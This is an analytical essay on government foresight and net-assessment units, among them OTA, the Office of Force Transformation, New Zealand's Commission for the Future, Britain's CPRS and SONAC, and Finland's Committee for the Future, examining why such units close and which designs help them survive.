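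Gabbard's reorganisation also drew praise, which her office collected in ODNI's *ICYMI* (2025). An anonymous Senate source, for example, told the conservative website Breitbart that she had "knocked it out of the park". The praise was for the reorganisation as a whole and is not evidence about the draft.

The timing of the reports probably harmed the series as much as anything in the text. Analysts write most of each edition under one president so that it is ready for the next. In 2017 the council published before the handover, when the incoming administration could not intervene. The 2025 edition was still a draft when Trump returned to office, so people who distrusted the previous administration decided whether to publish it.

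### What is left

There is no public sign of an official successor to *Global Trends*. The closest equivalent is the annual threat report that Congress has required since 2021. It has more authority than *Global Trends* had, because it represents the intelligence agencies' collective view, but it covers a much shorter period. ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) concentrates on threats "primarily during the next year".

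The US intelligence agencies' yearly assessments take AI seriously. The 2026 assessment has a separate section on AI, and Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) found the subject far more prominent than in the two previous years. The agencies called AI a "defining technology for the 21st century", described its use in combat and named China as the most capable competitor to the United States. A yearly report can keep up with events that a four-year report would miss, but nobody can use it to think about who would hold power in 2040 if machines did most of the work.

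Private organisations do some of the same work. The Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036* is part of a yearly series on long-term trends, and Burrows has worked on foresight at the Atlantic Council and the Stimson Center since leaving government. These groups can consult as many experts as the National Intelligence Council did, but they can't check their conclusions against secret intelligence or expect a new president's staff to read them.

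Gabbard, who made the decision, has since left office. *Tulsi Gabbard Takes the Exit Ramp* (Defense Priorities, 2026) discussed her departure in May. A successor could restore the series without asking Congress, but would have to hire a new team and repeat months of consultation.

### A public report or a secret one?

The biggest advantage of the council's reports over the work of the Office of Net Assessment is that outsiders can check them. Anyone can download the 2012 edition and see that AI is not among its black swans. Nobody outside the government can check the office's 2016 study of AI, which is known mainly from a few flattering conclusions. Publication also let the council correct mistakes before they mattered. Foreign experts had complained that earlier editions took America's central role for granted, and in 2012 the council added a chapter on how that role might change.

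The National Intelligence Council also reached far more people than the office did. Its website described the 2012 edition, *Global Trends 2030*, as the most widely disseminated up to that time, whereas some of the office's papers had only one or two readers. But if one of those readers was the Secretary of Defense, he could quickly change a budget in response. It is hard to find a decision about AI that an American president made because of *Global Trends*.

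The main drawback of publishing the reports was that it limited what the council could write. The council could describe Chinese and American strengths in general terms, but a frank public comparison of the two countries' military AI would have revealed to China where American systems were weak. A secret office can make that comparison, which is probably the most useful one for a Secretary worried about AI. The council also had to write for everyone from foreign ministers to students, which encourages statements that nobody can object to, such as the 2017 warning that AI might change industries too fast.

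Publication also exposed the council to political attack, but secrecy would not have protected it. In spring 2025 the council wrote a classified assessment that Venezuela's government was not controlling the gang Tren de Aragua, contradicting a claim Trump had made to justify deportations. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reports that Gabbard's chief of staff asked for "some rewriting" so that the document would not be "used against the DNI or POTUS". Lawfare's *Executive Branch Intelligence* recounts that the CIA later withdrew 19 finished reports that its director said were not objective. Hardly anyone had read the Office of Net Assessment's work, yet Hegseth closed the office five months before Gabbard abolished the Strategic Futures Group.

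As a compromise between the two forms, the agencies sometimes write a classified estimate, which can include sensitive evidence, and publish only its main judgements. ODNI did this with an estimate of how countries would use hostile acts short of war through 2030. The agencies could do the same for AI in the 2030s, keeping the comparison of American and Chinese systems secret and publishing the dated forecasts so that outsiders could score them.

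## Why do government foresight units lose influence?

The Office of Net Assessment and the Strategic Futures Group closed about five months apart in 2025, and the officials who closed them gave different reasons. Governments have been shutting similar units for decades, and there are at least six common explanations. Each needs a test it could fail, because otherwise almost any closure could seem to confirm all six.

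A unit can also lose influence without closing if ministers stop reading its work. Outsiders can rarely see this happen, so most of the evidence concerns closures.

### Six explanations

The most familiar explanation is that these units depend on one patron. A powerful official sets up a unit or reads its papers closely, and nobody else defends it after that official leaves. First Branch Forecast's *Foresight in the Federal Government* (2020), a summary of a survey of American agencies, noted that turnover among leaders can weaken support for foresight. In Malaysia, Omar Abdul Rahman promoted foresight from 1984 as the prime minister's science adviser. When the government changed in 2018, the adviser's office closed and the new government dropped the national plan for 2050.

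This explanation would look wrong if units usually outlived their patrons, or closed while their patrons were still in power. One unit, the Netherlands Scientific Council for Government Policy, has survived since 1972. *Features of effective systemic foresight in governments around the world Case studies* (School of International Futures, 2021) says that Dutch foresight bodies are strong enough to last without a champion.

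Urgent tasks may also crowd out distant ones. The School of International Futures' *Features of effective systemic foresight in governments around the world* (2021), which compares eight countries for the British government, concluded that daily pressures overwhelm demand for long-term thinking. If this were the main cause, foresight should shrink in a crisis, but a deep recession in Finland in the early 1990s led many ministries to take it up, and parliament to create a Committee for the Future in 1993. Covid-19 had mixed effects, from much greater demand for foresight to sharp cuts in long-term planning. Crowding out probably explains why papers go unread better than why units close, because a busy minister can ignore a unit without abolishing it.

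A unit may make enemies by finding that an expensive programme will not work. The people who run the programme then have a reason to attack the unit, and they usually have more money and allies. This explanation would be weaker if the unit's budget kept growing after the study, or if the people who closed the unit had no stake in the programme.

Officials often leave office before the forecasts written for them can be checked. A new Defense Secretary took over about every three and a half years between 1973 and 2015, so a 20-year forecast could be checked only about six Secretaries later. Policymakers told the School of International Futures that they valued foresight, but its researchers found it much harder to trace a change in policy to a particular study. If late feedback were the main reason units lose influence, those doing short-term work should be less likely to lose it than those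 looking thirty years ahead.

Most foresight units also lack a constituency. They build no weapons and pay no benefits, so few voters or companies lose anything when one closes. A unit that closed despite many powerful defenders, or lasted for decades without any, would be evidence against this explanation.

Finally, a larger department may absorb the unit into its ordinary staff work. The analysts keep their jobs but spend their days in meetings, and they can no longer choose what to study. A unit that gained influence after moving into a bigger organisation would be evidence against this explanation. Singapore may be an example, since its foresight work expanded after its scenario-planning office moved from the defence ministry to the prime minister's office in 1995. Absorption also doesn't explain why anyone wanted to absorb the unit.

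### Or was the work not good enough?

Officials who close a unit often give the simpler explanation that its work was vague, duplicated what others were doing or cost too much. Many foresight specialists have an interest in rejecting this explanation because they earn their living from foresight. The School of International Futures, for example, advises governments on the subject, although it admits that evidence of foresight's impact is limited.

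If a unit lost influence because its work was poor, critics should be able to name bad studies, and their complaints should have started before any political quarrel. The government should also manage well enough without the unit. The explanation looks weaker if the government later builds something similar, or if the critics had previously praised the unit's work. Complaints about vagueness are the hardest to judge. Some vagueness is unavoidable, since nobody can honestly give a minister precise options for 2055, but some reports are vague because they were not thought through.

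### The Office of Technology Assessment

The US Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to give its members early warning of the good and bad effects of new technology. Many members felt outmatched by the president's experts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. OTA was much bigger than most foresight units, with up to 143 permanent staff and a budget of about $21 million in 1995. It produced about 750 studies and papers, which set out options without recommending any. OTA did not depend on one patron, because its board had six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties.

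Complaints about OTA's work began early, and some came from Democrats. In 1979 Senator Jim Sasser, who chaired the subcommittee that funded it, passed on colleagues' accusations that its studies were mediocre, duplicated other agencies' work and went unused. Other critics pointed out that reports could take 18 months or more and often arrived after Congress had decided. The Scientist's *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized* said that OTA's reports only "occasionally" had a clear, identifiable impact.

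The office's best-known quarrel was over the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Ronald Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. Ashton Carter, the future Defense Secretary, wrote a sceptical study of it for OTA. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused OTA staff of trying to discredit the plan, but also praised the agency's quality controls. Experts from the missile-defence programme disputed the study's accuracy. Three outside reviewers commended it, but OTA's director had chosen them and Heritage thought them unsympathetic to missile defence. Carter's scepticism now looks justified, because the United States never built the shield Reagan described.

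OTA's inflation-adjusted budget did not peak until 1992, so the quarrel was not the immediate cause of the closure. But it may have led Republicans to stop trusting OTA, and in January 1995 they took control of both houses of Congress for the first time in forty years.

The new Republican majority's promise to shrink the government, starting with Congress itself, triggered the closure of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). The formal reason was duplication. Ron Packard, the Republican who chaired the House subcommittee on Congress's own budget, argued that other agencies "can do the same thing as OTA", though in the same debate he called its service "invaluable". Two other Republicans, Amo Houghton and Henry Hyde, wanted to move most of the analysts and $15 million of the $22 million budget to the Congressional Research Service. The Senate's appropriations committee objected that the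 two bodies worked too differently and that a merger would harm the research service. Leary (1995), in *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors*, reported that OTA would close on 30 September. Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so the office still exists in law.

Some critics thought Newt Gingrich, the new Speaker of the House, wanted to get rid of experts who could recognise a bad idea. *Gingrich Said To Be Pro-Science but Anti-Expertise* (Mika, 2012) collects several such accusations, including one by Bruce Bartlett, a former Reagan adviser. Bartlett pointed out that Gingrich had also cut committees' budgets and closed a commission that gave state and local governments a voice in Congress. He took these actions as further evidence of hostility to expertise, but they fit a general drive to cut costs at least as well.

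Later events offer a test of the duplication argument. For several years nobody properly replaced OTA. In 2001 Congress told its auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to spend up to $500,000 on a trial assessment, but GAO produced only 16 assessments between 2002 and 2019, fewer than one a year. It then created a new office for science and technology and planned to expand it from 49 analysts to 140, close to OTA's old staff limit. So GAO could take over the work, as Packard had argued, but it needed more than twenty years to build the staff. Congress managed with few assessments in the meantime, which suggests either that it didn't need most of OTA's studies or that members didn't know what they were missing.

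### The Office of Force Transformation

Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld created the Office of Force Transformation in October 2001 to promote new ideas and experiments in the Pentagon. It spent more time on advocacy and prototypes than on studying the future, but like the Office of Net Assessment it was small and reported directly to the Secretary. Its director, the retired vice admiral Arthur Cebrowski, campaigned for a navy of hundreds of small, cheap, networked ships.

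Cebrowski left in February 2005 and died that November. Some officials then began to ask whether the Pentagon still needed the office, according to Nextgov's *DOD ends think-tank effort* (2006). In August 2006 the under secretary for policy, Eric Edelman, announced a reorganisation of his own staff that would take in part of the office. This was the immediate trigger for the office's closure on 1 October.

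The formal reason was that the Office of Force Transformation had succeeded. Terry Pudas, its acting director, said it had done its job as a catalyst and that larger organisations could now take its ideas further. In an interview in Satellite Today's *Office of Force Transformation Taking New Shape Inside DoD* (2006), he called it a "mischaracterization" to say the office was dissolving.

Rumsfeld let the Office of Force Transformation, his own project, close while he was still Secretary. Cebrowski was the patron the office could not do without. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, described him in Nextgov's *DOD decides to close Office of Force Transformation* (2006) as "the power, motivation and inspiration behind that office".

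Seven months after the decision, Nextgov's *Defense transformation searches for new identity* (2007) reported that the new policy office had about 20 people, who spent much of their time in meetings and were not leading any projects. John Garstka, who had worked in the old office, said its leaders used to seek project funding without asking for specific permission. He also doubted that being closer to policymakers brought more influence. Cebrowski had campaigned for unusual ideas, but Pudas now saw his role as explaining ideas without endorsing or rejecting them. This account is the clearest evidence for the absorption theory in any of these cases.

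Four technology projects, including a fast experimental ship called Stiletto, moved to the Pentagon's research directorate with four of the office's staff and continued as planned. Absorbing the office seems to have done less harm to projects that already had a budget and a prototype than to the promotion of new ideas.

It is unclear whether the Pentagon needed Cebrowski's office. Shortly before it closed, Kathleen Hicks, a former Pentagon planner, complained that nobody in the department was looking to the future and working out what it meant for present decisions. She overlooked Andrew Marshall's office, but that worked mostly in secret and could not replace Cebrowski as an advocate. Officials also could not easily tell whether the new arrangement was better. GAO (2008) found that the policy organisation still had to develop measures of its own progress.

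### New Zealand's Commission for the Future

A 1977 act created New Zealand's Commission for the Future, but the commission lasted only five years. The McGuinness Institute's *Revisiting Tomorrow* (2019) reproduces parts of the act. The commission looked thirty years ahead, paid special attention to science and technology, and had to make its findings available to every member of Parliament. Its members included a government minister and an opposition politician.

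By April 1981 the government was dissatisfied with the commission. *Shortcomings in planning N.Z.'s future*, a newspaper article by Riddell, reported complaints that the commission's work was too vague and academic and its publications full of jargon, when ministers wanted concrete options. The commission's chief executive, Dick Ryan, had also resigned to stand for a rival party in that year's election. Riddell thought the government might have forgiven Ryan's politics but was unlikely to forgive his criticism of where the country was heading. That criticism was probably the trigger, though nobody in the government gave it as a reason.

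Robert Muldoon's government, which had set up the commission, won the election and decided to abolish the commission. Only Parliament could repeal the law, so the government removed the staff first. In April 1982, The Press' *Commission will continue to function* reported that the commission would effectively stop work on 12 May but still exist in law. Officially, this was a transfer of functions. Papers Past's *Planning Council to be reduced* reported that some of the work would pass to the Planning Council, an advisory body with a shorter horizon, while the government cut the council from 14 members to eight and reduced its budget. The council closed in 1991.

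Some of the commission's work has aged well. A 1981 report on communications imagined a farmer who watched rugby on a wrist terminal and whose daughter was graduating from a British university without ever having left the South Island. In another report, George Preddey advised farm and energy planners to take account of climate modellers' agreement that carbon dioxide would warm the planet. The McGuinness Institute, which promotes foresight, chose these examples, so they are probably among the best. But these forecasts gave ministers little to decide in 1981, so the complaint about vagueness could have been fair even though the forecasts were good.

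The commission's reports could be unwelcome as well as vague. *Future Contingencies 4. Nuclear Disaster* (Preddey, Kjellström and colleagues, 1982) examined what a nuclear war would mean for New Zealand. But it came out in March, and Preddey was under notice by April, so it was probably too late to influence the decision.

### Britain's Central Policy Review Staff

The Central Policy Review Staff was a small British government unit that advised ministers collectively. Prime Minister Edward Heath created it in 1971, and it survived for nine years after he left office. It is an imperfect comparison because it mostly looked a few years ahead, but the government has since declassified much of what ministers and officials wrote about it in private.

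The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Government machinery* (2013) lists the documents in Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher's file on the unit. In December 1981 she still wanted the unit's help with strategy for the next five years. On 2 September 1982 her economic adviser, Alan Walters, told her that virtually all the proposals in its unemployment study had appeared before and that they lacked precision.

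A week later the Cabinet discussed the unit's paper on long-term public spending. According to The Independent, the options included replacing free health care with compulsory private insurance, charging for education and making sweeping cuts to defence. Nigel Lawson, then energy secretary, remembered the meeting as "the nearest thing to a Cabinet riot" of Thatcher's time in office. The unit had got into trouble over work that a minister had requested, since the chancellor, Geoffrey Howe, had commissioned the paper. By November Thatcher was writing that the unit had "far too many staff" for its work.

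The order of events supports the poor-value explanation. Walters had complained about a different study before the Cabinet row, so critics already doubted the quality of the unit's work. The row probably still damaged the unit, because its customers were the ministers who had reacted angrily to its paper.

Thatcher's government announced the closure of the Central Policy Review Staff (CPRS) on 16 June 1983, a week after she won re-election (Margaret Thatcher Foundation, *Abolition of CPRS announced*). The election was the immediate trigger, or at least the opportunity. In Hansard (1983), Thatcher called the unit "a valuable source of policy analysis" and gave duplication as the formal reason for closing it. She said departments now had their own long-term planners, and the Cabinet Office and her own policy unit could do the remaining work.

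Her government claimed that others were doing the same work, but did not check whether departments had taken it over. In 1984 an MP asked how many more long-term planners departments had hired since the closure, and a Treasury minister replied that finding out would cost too much, according to Hansard (1984). Two of the staff moved to the prime minister's policy unit, according to Hansard (1993). That unit cost about £155,000 in 1983-84, roughly a seventh of the £1.1 million that the review staff had cost the year before, so the closure did save money.

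### Which explanations fit which case?

| Explanation | Office of Technology Assessment | Office of Force Transformation | Commission for the Future | Central Policy Review Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One patron | No, it had a board from both parties | Yes, its director | Weak, its founding chairman was still there | No, it outlasted Heath |
| Urgent tasks | Partly, reports missed decisions | Partly, after the move | Partly, ministers wanted concrete options | Weak, it already did near-term work |
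| Threatening findings | Partly, but eleven years earlier | Weak, despite the small-ships campaign | Partly, through Ryan's criticism | Partly, the spending paper |
| Late feedback | Not tested | Not tested | Possible, it closed 25 years before its horizon | Weak, most of its work was near-term |
| No constituency | Partly, it had defenders but too few | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Absorption | No, the merger failed | Yes | Partly, some functions moved | Barely, two staff moved to the policy unit |
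| Vague, duplicated or poor value | Partly, on duplication and speed | Partly, on duplication | Partly, on vagueness | Yes |

Lack of a constituency comes closest to explaining every case, but it is also the easiest explanation to apply in hindsight, because any unit that closes can be said to have had too few defenders. The explanation would be more convincing if someone could measure a unit's support before it came under threat.

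Several of these explanations can apply at once. Threatening findings or poor work can give somebody a reason to close a unit, and nobody stops them if the unit has lost its patron or has a weak constituency. Poor work alone often isn't enough to get a unit closed. Critics were accusing OTA of duplication and mediocrity at least 16 years before it closed, and its budget grew for most of that time.

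Andrew Krepinevich's argument that new leaders are the greatest danger fits only OTA. Rumsfeld and Muldoon closed units they had created, and Thatcher had been in office for four years. But all four closures came when leaders were already making changes, either after an election or during a wider reorganisation. A unit with weak support may be safe until such changes begin, when it becomes easy to remove. Governments reorganise so often that this could be a coincidence.

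### Famous closures and quiet survivors

Four cases are too few to show which of these dangers matters most, especially since they come from three countries with similar political traditions. They are also among the best documented, because journalists and politicians argued about them. Health Canada opened a foresight unit in 2006 and closed it in 2009. The School of International Futures mentions this in one line of a timeline and gives no reason for the closure. Units that close this quietly may do so for more ordinary reasons, such as a manager changing jobs.

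Studies of good practice have the opposite bias. IBM Center for The Business of Government (2025) based its 27 recommendations partly on interviews at four foresight units, all still operating. *Strategic Foresight in Public Policy* (Habegger, 2010) looked for success factors in Britain, Singapore and the Netherlands. Studies like these can show what survivors have in common, but not whether the units that closed had the same features. For example, if eight in ten closed units and eight in ten survivors depended on one patron, that dependence would do little to explain the closures. Singapore's foresight work, which has lasted since 1991, also had a very senior champion.

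A fairer study would start with a full list of units and follow all of them. *Strategic Foresight in the Federal Government* drew on interviews with people who worked on foresight in 19 American agencies and found that such work was increasing, which is hard to see from a history of closures. Returning to those agencies would show which units had lasted, and whether they had patrons, critics or unwelcome findings. *Strategic Foresight in U.S. Agencies* covers one long-lived example, the US Coast Guard's scenario programme. The Coast Guard builds the exercise into its four-year planning cycle, so each new commandant receives a report before issuing a plan.

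A foresight unit's survival does not show that anyone heeds its work. Djakonoff, Chua and Febriastati regard Finland and Singapore as leaders in foresight, but found that both still have trouble fully integrating it into government decisions. Canada's central unit, Policy Horizons Canada, has lasted through several governments and judges its influence partly by how much its users value and request its work. This feedback is useful, but ministers can value a report and ask for another without changing any decisions.

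## Which institutional designs keep foresight units alive and heeded?

Finland's parliament has had a Committee for the Future since 1993, and two political scientists who studied it think it has lasted partly because it threatens nobody. A unit can therefore survive for decades without anyone having to act on its work. A unit that gets things done can also be short-lived. Arthur Cebrowski's Office of Force Transformation, for example, got an experimental ship to sea but closed after five years.

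A foresight unit's survival is easier to measure than its influence, because we can count the years it has lasted and the changes of government it has survived. Showing influence requires finding a decision that would have been different without the unit, and few such decisions are public.

### A founding statute

Australia's Office of National Assessments, which is unrelated to the Pentagon's similarly named office, began work in February 1978 under a 1977 act. The act made its director-general an independent officer whom nobody could direct on the content of an assessment. The office answered to the Prime Minister, so it was outside the defence and foreign ministries whose policies it had to judge.

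Australia's Office of National Assessments lasted nearly 41 years and outlived four changes of ruling party. In December 2018 the government folded it into a new Office of National Intelligence, which also coordinates the country's other intelligence agencies. The move placed the office's work in a larger organisation, whereas the Pentagon's absorption of Cebrowski's office mostly meant more meetings for his staff.

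The statute probably explains only part of the office's long life. In 2015 the office had 138 staff and a budget of A$54.7 million, and it reported to the Prime Minister on current events as well as longer trends. A Prime Minister who closed it would have missed its work within days, so its survival is weak evidence that a statute would protect a unit of a dozen people who wrote only about the 2050s.

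Legal independence also did not stop politicians from misusing the office's work. In 2001 Prime Minister John Howard publicly cited one of its assessments to support claims about asylum seekers at sea. The assessment later leaked and turned out to rest on ministers' own press releases. In 2003 Andrew Wilkie, an analyst at the office, resigned over what he considered the government's selective and exaggerated use of intelligence on Iraq. A parliamentary committee later found that the office's view of Iraqi weapons had hardened abruptly in September 2002, and suggested that its analysts might have been responding, perhaps unconsciously, to government policy. The Defence Intelligence Organisation, which had no comparable legal independence, stayed more sceptical.

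After these failures, an inquiry under Philip Flood, who had once run the office, recommended doubling its budget. A useful agency with legal standing can apparently survive a serious mistake, though its survival is not always good for the quality of its advice.

### What a statute could not protect

The Pentagon's weapons-testing office is a harder case, because a Defense Secretary wanted to shrink it. Congress created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to find out whether new weapons work. By law, the Pentagon can't put a major weapon into full-rate production until the director has reported on its tests.

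On 27 May 2025 Pete Hegseth ordered the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to drop all "non-statutory or redundant functions". His memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), limited the office to 30 civilians, with no more than one senior executive, and 15 military staff. He put its senior leaders on leave, brought in an acting director from the Navy and gave officials a week to end its contracts for support staff. The office lost about 74% of its staff and nearly 80% of its budget, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026).

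Still, Hegseth kept the testing office open and promised that it would perform its "core statutory function". He had closed the Office of Net Assessment that March, although a statute also required him to maintain an organisation for net assessment. The most likely reason for the difference is that other people in the Pentagon need the testing director's reports before they can buy weapons, whereas no work stops if nobody writes a net assessment.

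The law set no minimum for staff or money, and the effects of the changes took about a year to document. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), which Congress's auditors at GAO published on 30 June 2026, found that the changes had streamlined some processes but left the remaining staff with more work than they could handle. The office had 173 weapon programmes on its oversight list in 2025. That is almost four for each of the 45 people in Hegseth's plan, even counting those with administrative jobs.

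Staff told the auditors that they had taken on programmes in unfamiliar fields. They thought the loss of expertise made it more likely that troops would receive weapons with unrecorded shortcomings. They also worried that the armed services could use a faster purchasing route to avoid some tests. The end of one support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months. This is evidence of lost capacity but not yet of bad weapons, which could take years to come to light.

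In August 2026 two Democrats in Congress, Elizabeth Warren and Donald Norcross, protested that the office had taken its public reports off its website. The law requires the office to publish its annual reports to Congress, but readers now need a Defense Department identity card to see them. An official explained that foreign adversaries could use AI to piece together a detailed picture of American weaknesses from the reports. That worry is reasonable, but the way to act on it is to ask Congress to change the law.

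A statute with specific duties kept the testing office open but preserved very little else about it. The statute also gave Congress something to enforce. The Senate ordered the auditors' study, and by June 2026 the office was reviewing its own workload in response to questions from Congress. There is no public sign of a similar audit of the Office of Net Assessment's closure.

### A home in parliament

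Finland's committee exists because two members of parliament from Helsinki University of Technology, a Green and a conservative, built a cross-party majority for the idea during the recession of the early 1990s. Many of their colleagues thought it unnecessary. *Encouraging a longer time horizon* (Koskimaa and Raunio, 2020) recounts that the constitutional law committee voted 13 to 4 in December 1999 against giving it permanent status. The full parliament then approved permanent status by 96 votes to 73.

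The parties appoint the committee's 17 members in proportion to party strength, and it has four clerks and about €70,000 a year for research. It handles almost no legislation. The government must send parliament a report on a long-term subject, such as ageing or the future of work, once in each four-year term. The committee hears dozens of experts and drafts parliament's reply, which can include resolutions on what the government should do. The government reports each year on how it has responded, and a resolution stays in force, even after an election, until the committee ends it.

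This is a clever arrangement because a new government can't just stop answering. Only parliament can remove the duty to report.

The best evidence that the duty affects policy comes from 2009. According to Markku Wilenius, a Finnish futures researcher, the government used that year's report to set the country's first long-term target for cutting emissions and to examine how Finland could cut them by at least 80%. Six years later, Finland put an 80% cut by 2050 into law. But the Prime Minister's office, not the committee, prepared the report, and European leaders were agreeing on similar targets at the time. Finland would probably have adopted a target anyway, perhaps a little later.

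Most of the committee's resolutions are less concrete and tend to spread responsibility over several ministries, so it is hard to check whether anyone has carried them out. The committee also usually replies to the government at the very end of the term, when parliament is busy with other things. The Committee for the Future (2011) proposed an earlier timetable to leave time for a proper debate, but Koskimaa and Raunio described the same problem nine years later. The committee issued 76 publications between 2000 and 2018, and several people told Koskimaa and Raunio that few members of parliament had time for such long reports.

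The committee's main effect may be on the people who serve on it. Of the six prime ministers who took office between 2000 and early 2019, four had been members. Jyrki Katainen said the committee had significantly affected his political priorities, though he said this at its 25th anniversary ball, where praise was to be expected. Juha Sipilä started policies on subjects he had worked on there. This is some evidence of influence, but ambitious politicians may choose the committee, and Sipilä may have worked on those subjects because he already cared about them.

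Koskimaa and Raunio interviewed 14 people, six of whom were current or former committee members or chairs and so had reason to think well of it. They still found that the committee's influence was mostly indirect and that one could regard it as a "harmless sideshow". *Towards Long Term Governance* similarly finds that foresight has only a limited influence on decisions in Finland as a whole, despite decades of practice. At least seven other parliaments have future committees, so the design is popular with legislators, who may like it because it is harmless, which is also why Finnish ministers tolerate it.

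### A place near the head of government

Singapore's foresight unit is much closer to power. In the 1980s a deputy secretary in the Ministry of Defence proposed borrowing scenario planning from the oil company Shell, and in 1995 the government set up an office for it under the Prime Minister. Centre for Strategic Futures' *Foresight for Governance in Singapore* (2019) reports that the office was renamed in 2003 and that the government created the present Centre for Strategic Futures inside it in 2009. The centre has a dozen or so staff, according to Brunswick Group's *What are the odds*, about as many as the Office of Net Assessment had.

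In 2015 the centre moved again, into a new Strategy Group under the head of the civil service. Similar reorganisations have closed units elsewhere, but Singapore's foresight work has continued through all of its own.

One explanation is that the centre's patrons are permanent officials. Its founder, Peter Ho, was head of the civil service. He retired in 2010 but is still the centre's senior adviser, and one of his successors chaired its advisory board. Such officials usually stay longer than ministers and have less reason to scrap a predecessor's project. The other explanation is that the same party has governed Singapore since 1959, so the centre has never faced a government that distrusted its predecessor. One country's experience isn't enough to separate the two explanations. Peter Ong, a later head of the civil service, wrote in the foreword to the Centre for Strategic Futures' *Conversations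 for the Future* that "we cannot promise universal solutions".

The staff of the Centre for Strategic Futures try to keep some distance from daily business. In *Foresight 2014* (2014), they described themselves as "at the heart of the government" but free to study issues that nobody yet considers urgent. In a later volume, the centre said this requires "a degree of independence" from the current concerns of policy units, which it tries to "nudge". This freedom seems to rest on custom, so a head of the civil service could probably end it by issuing a memo.

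Public examples of decisions that the centre changed are hard to find. The best evidence of its influence comes from its own history, which records that other agencies have set up foresight teams. Those teams give the centre allies, which most foresight units lack. But a ministry can set up a foresight team without changing any of its policies.

### A licensed challenger in the ministry

Britain's Ministry of Defence set up an office whose job included telling the Defence Secretary when he was wrong. Defence Secretary Gavin Williamson announced a net assessment unit in 2018, after the think tank Policy Exchange had argued for one. In December 2020 a later Defence Secretary, Ben Wallace, announced a stronger version, the Secretary of State's Office for Net Assessment and Challenge (SONAC). SONAC was supposed to "ask uncomfortable questions of ourselves", according to *Eliminating the Pentagon's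 think tank is a senseless mistake*, an opinion article in The Hill by a former clerk of the House of Commons defence committee.

After announcing SONAC, the Ministry of Defence told Parliament in 2021 that it had not yet settled the office's size or budget. SONAC opened in January 2022 and reported directly to Wallace, as Policy Exchange's *The MoD’s newly independent ‘net assessment’ capability can make a huge difference* (2022) noted. Its first director was Rob Johnson, an Oxford academic. His staff ran war games and red teams, groups that attack a plan as an enemy or a sceptic would. They also compared Britain and its allies with their rivals in social cohesion, diplomatic support, economic strength and science, as well as military force.

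In October 2022 Johnson told the House of Lords International Relations and Defence Committee that ministers' policies had "broadly proven to be correct", and defended the government's choice to rely on technology more than on numbers (*Defence concepts and capabilities*, 2022). He left in 2024 and soon warned in the Financial Times that the armed forces were unprepared for "conflict of any scale" (Changing Character of War Centre, *Rob Johnson in the FT*). By June 2026 he was blunter, writing in *How to solve Britain's defence crisis* (Johnson, 2026) that the forces lacked ships, guns, munitions and people, and that the word he heard most often in the ministry was "paralysis".

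He may have told Wallace all this in private, which was his job, and the forces' condition may have worsened after 2022. But if the government's official challenger had serious doubts, outsiders could not have learned of them from his evidence. A minister can allow criticism on the understanding that it stays private.

SONAC's clearest link to a decision is modest. It invited the public to send ideas for the 2023 statement of defence policy in the Ministry of Defence's *Call for submissions to shape the next Defence Command Paper*. In the ministry's news story about a handbook from its scientists, Wallace said that the results of war games had been "central to our decision-making", but he did not mention SONAC's games in particular.

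The office outlasted its founder. Modern Civil Service's *Skills* (2023) describes it advising Grant Shapps, Wallace's successor, and it survived the change of ruling party in July 2024. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the new government would abolish it. Pollard (2025), a junior defence minister, answered that there were "no plans" to do so and that its roughly thirty staff would continue their war games and long-term assessments.

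SONAC's standing had changed, however. John Healey, the Defence Secretary, had chosen Malcolm Chalmers of the defence think tank RUSI as his strategic adviser and head of review and challenge. Chalmers would set SONAC's tasks without managing its staff. Pollard said in a second answer that Chalmers would not directly replace the director, and that a civil servant at deputy director level would run the office from day to day. The arrangement could have helped SONAC if Healey listened to Chalmers. It also put Chalmers, who owed his job to Healey, between the analysts and the minister.

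Chalmers started in August 2025, according to RUSI's *Malcolm Chalmers*. Ten months later Healey resigned as Defence Secretary over defence spending, and Airforce Technology reported that Dan Jarvis had replaced him. A new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, then gave the job to Wes Streeting on 20 July 2026 (Page and Lunden, 2026). The ministry had three Defence Secretaries in less than six weeks. There is no public announcement that any of them closed SONAC, but Pollard's answers are the last clear official statement that it would stay open. SONAC has probably survived, but it is less certain who reads its work.

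### Independence or access?

Leaders read a foresight unit's papers when the papers help with their own problems. Analysts who work close to a leader and want to keep that attention learn to write about those problems, because the leader may stop reading if they don't. Analysts further away can study whatever they like, but nobody has to take notice of their work.

Suppose two units each write 20 papers a year. The first works next door to the minister, who reads all 20 but asked for 18 of them. The second works in parliament and chooses all its own subjects, but the minister reads only two of its papers. In both cases, the minister reads only two papers a year that he did not ask for, and those are the papers that justify having an independent unit.

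Distance from ministers also protects a foresight unit less than it appears to. New Zealand's Commission for the Future and the US Office of Technology Assessment had their own statutes and no minister in charge of their analysis, yet both lost their staff. The Finnish committee has been safer mainly because nobody would gain much by closing it. It costs little, and other committees don't have to share their power over legislation with it.

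Some of the dependence that comes with access is avoidable. A minister can see an analyst every week without controlling what the analyst studies, who reads the results or the unit's next budget. Designers tend to include one safeguard and omit others. Australia's act protected the content of assessments. Section 904, the American law on net assessment, protected the director's access to the Secretary but not the unit's choice of subjects or its budget.

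It also helps a foresight unit to report to someone outside the ministry. The Pentagon's testing director reports to Congress as well as to the Secretary, so members of Congress knew what they were losing when Hegseth cut the director's office. Many of the Office of Net Assessment's papers went to so few people that hardly anyone outside the Pentagon could have named one they would miss.

### Which features does the evidence support?

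The table rates how well these cases, and the closures in other countries, support each feature. Because there are so few bodies and their political systems differ so much, even "fairly strong" means only that the evidence points one way and has a plausible explanation.

| Feature | Evidence that it helps a unit survive | Evidence that it helps a unit change decisions |
|---|---|---|
| A founding statute | Fairly strong for the legal body, weak for its staff and money | Very weak |
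| Work that other officials need | Fairly strong | Moderate, though the need is usually short-term |
| A duty on government to respond | Moderate | Some, mainly Finland's 2009 report |
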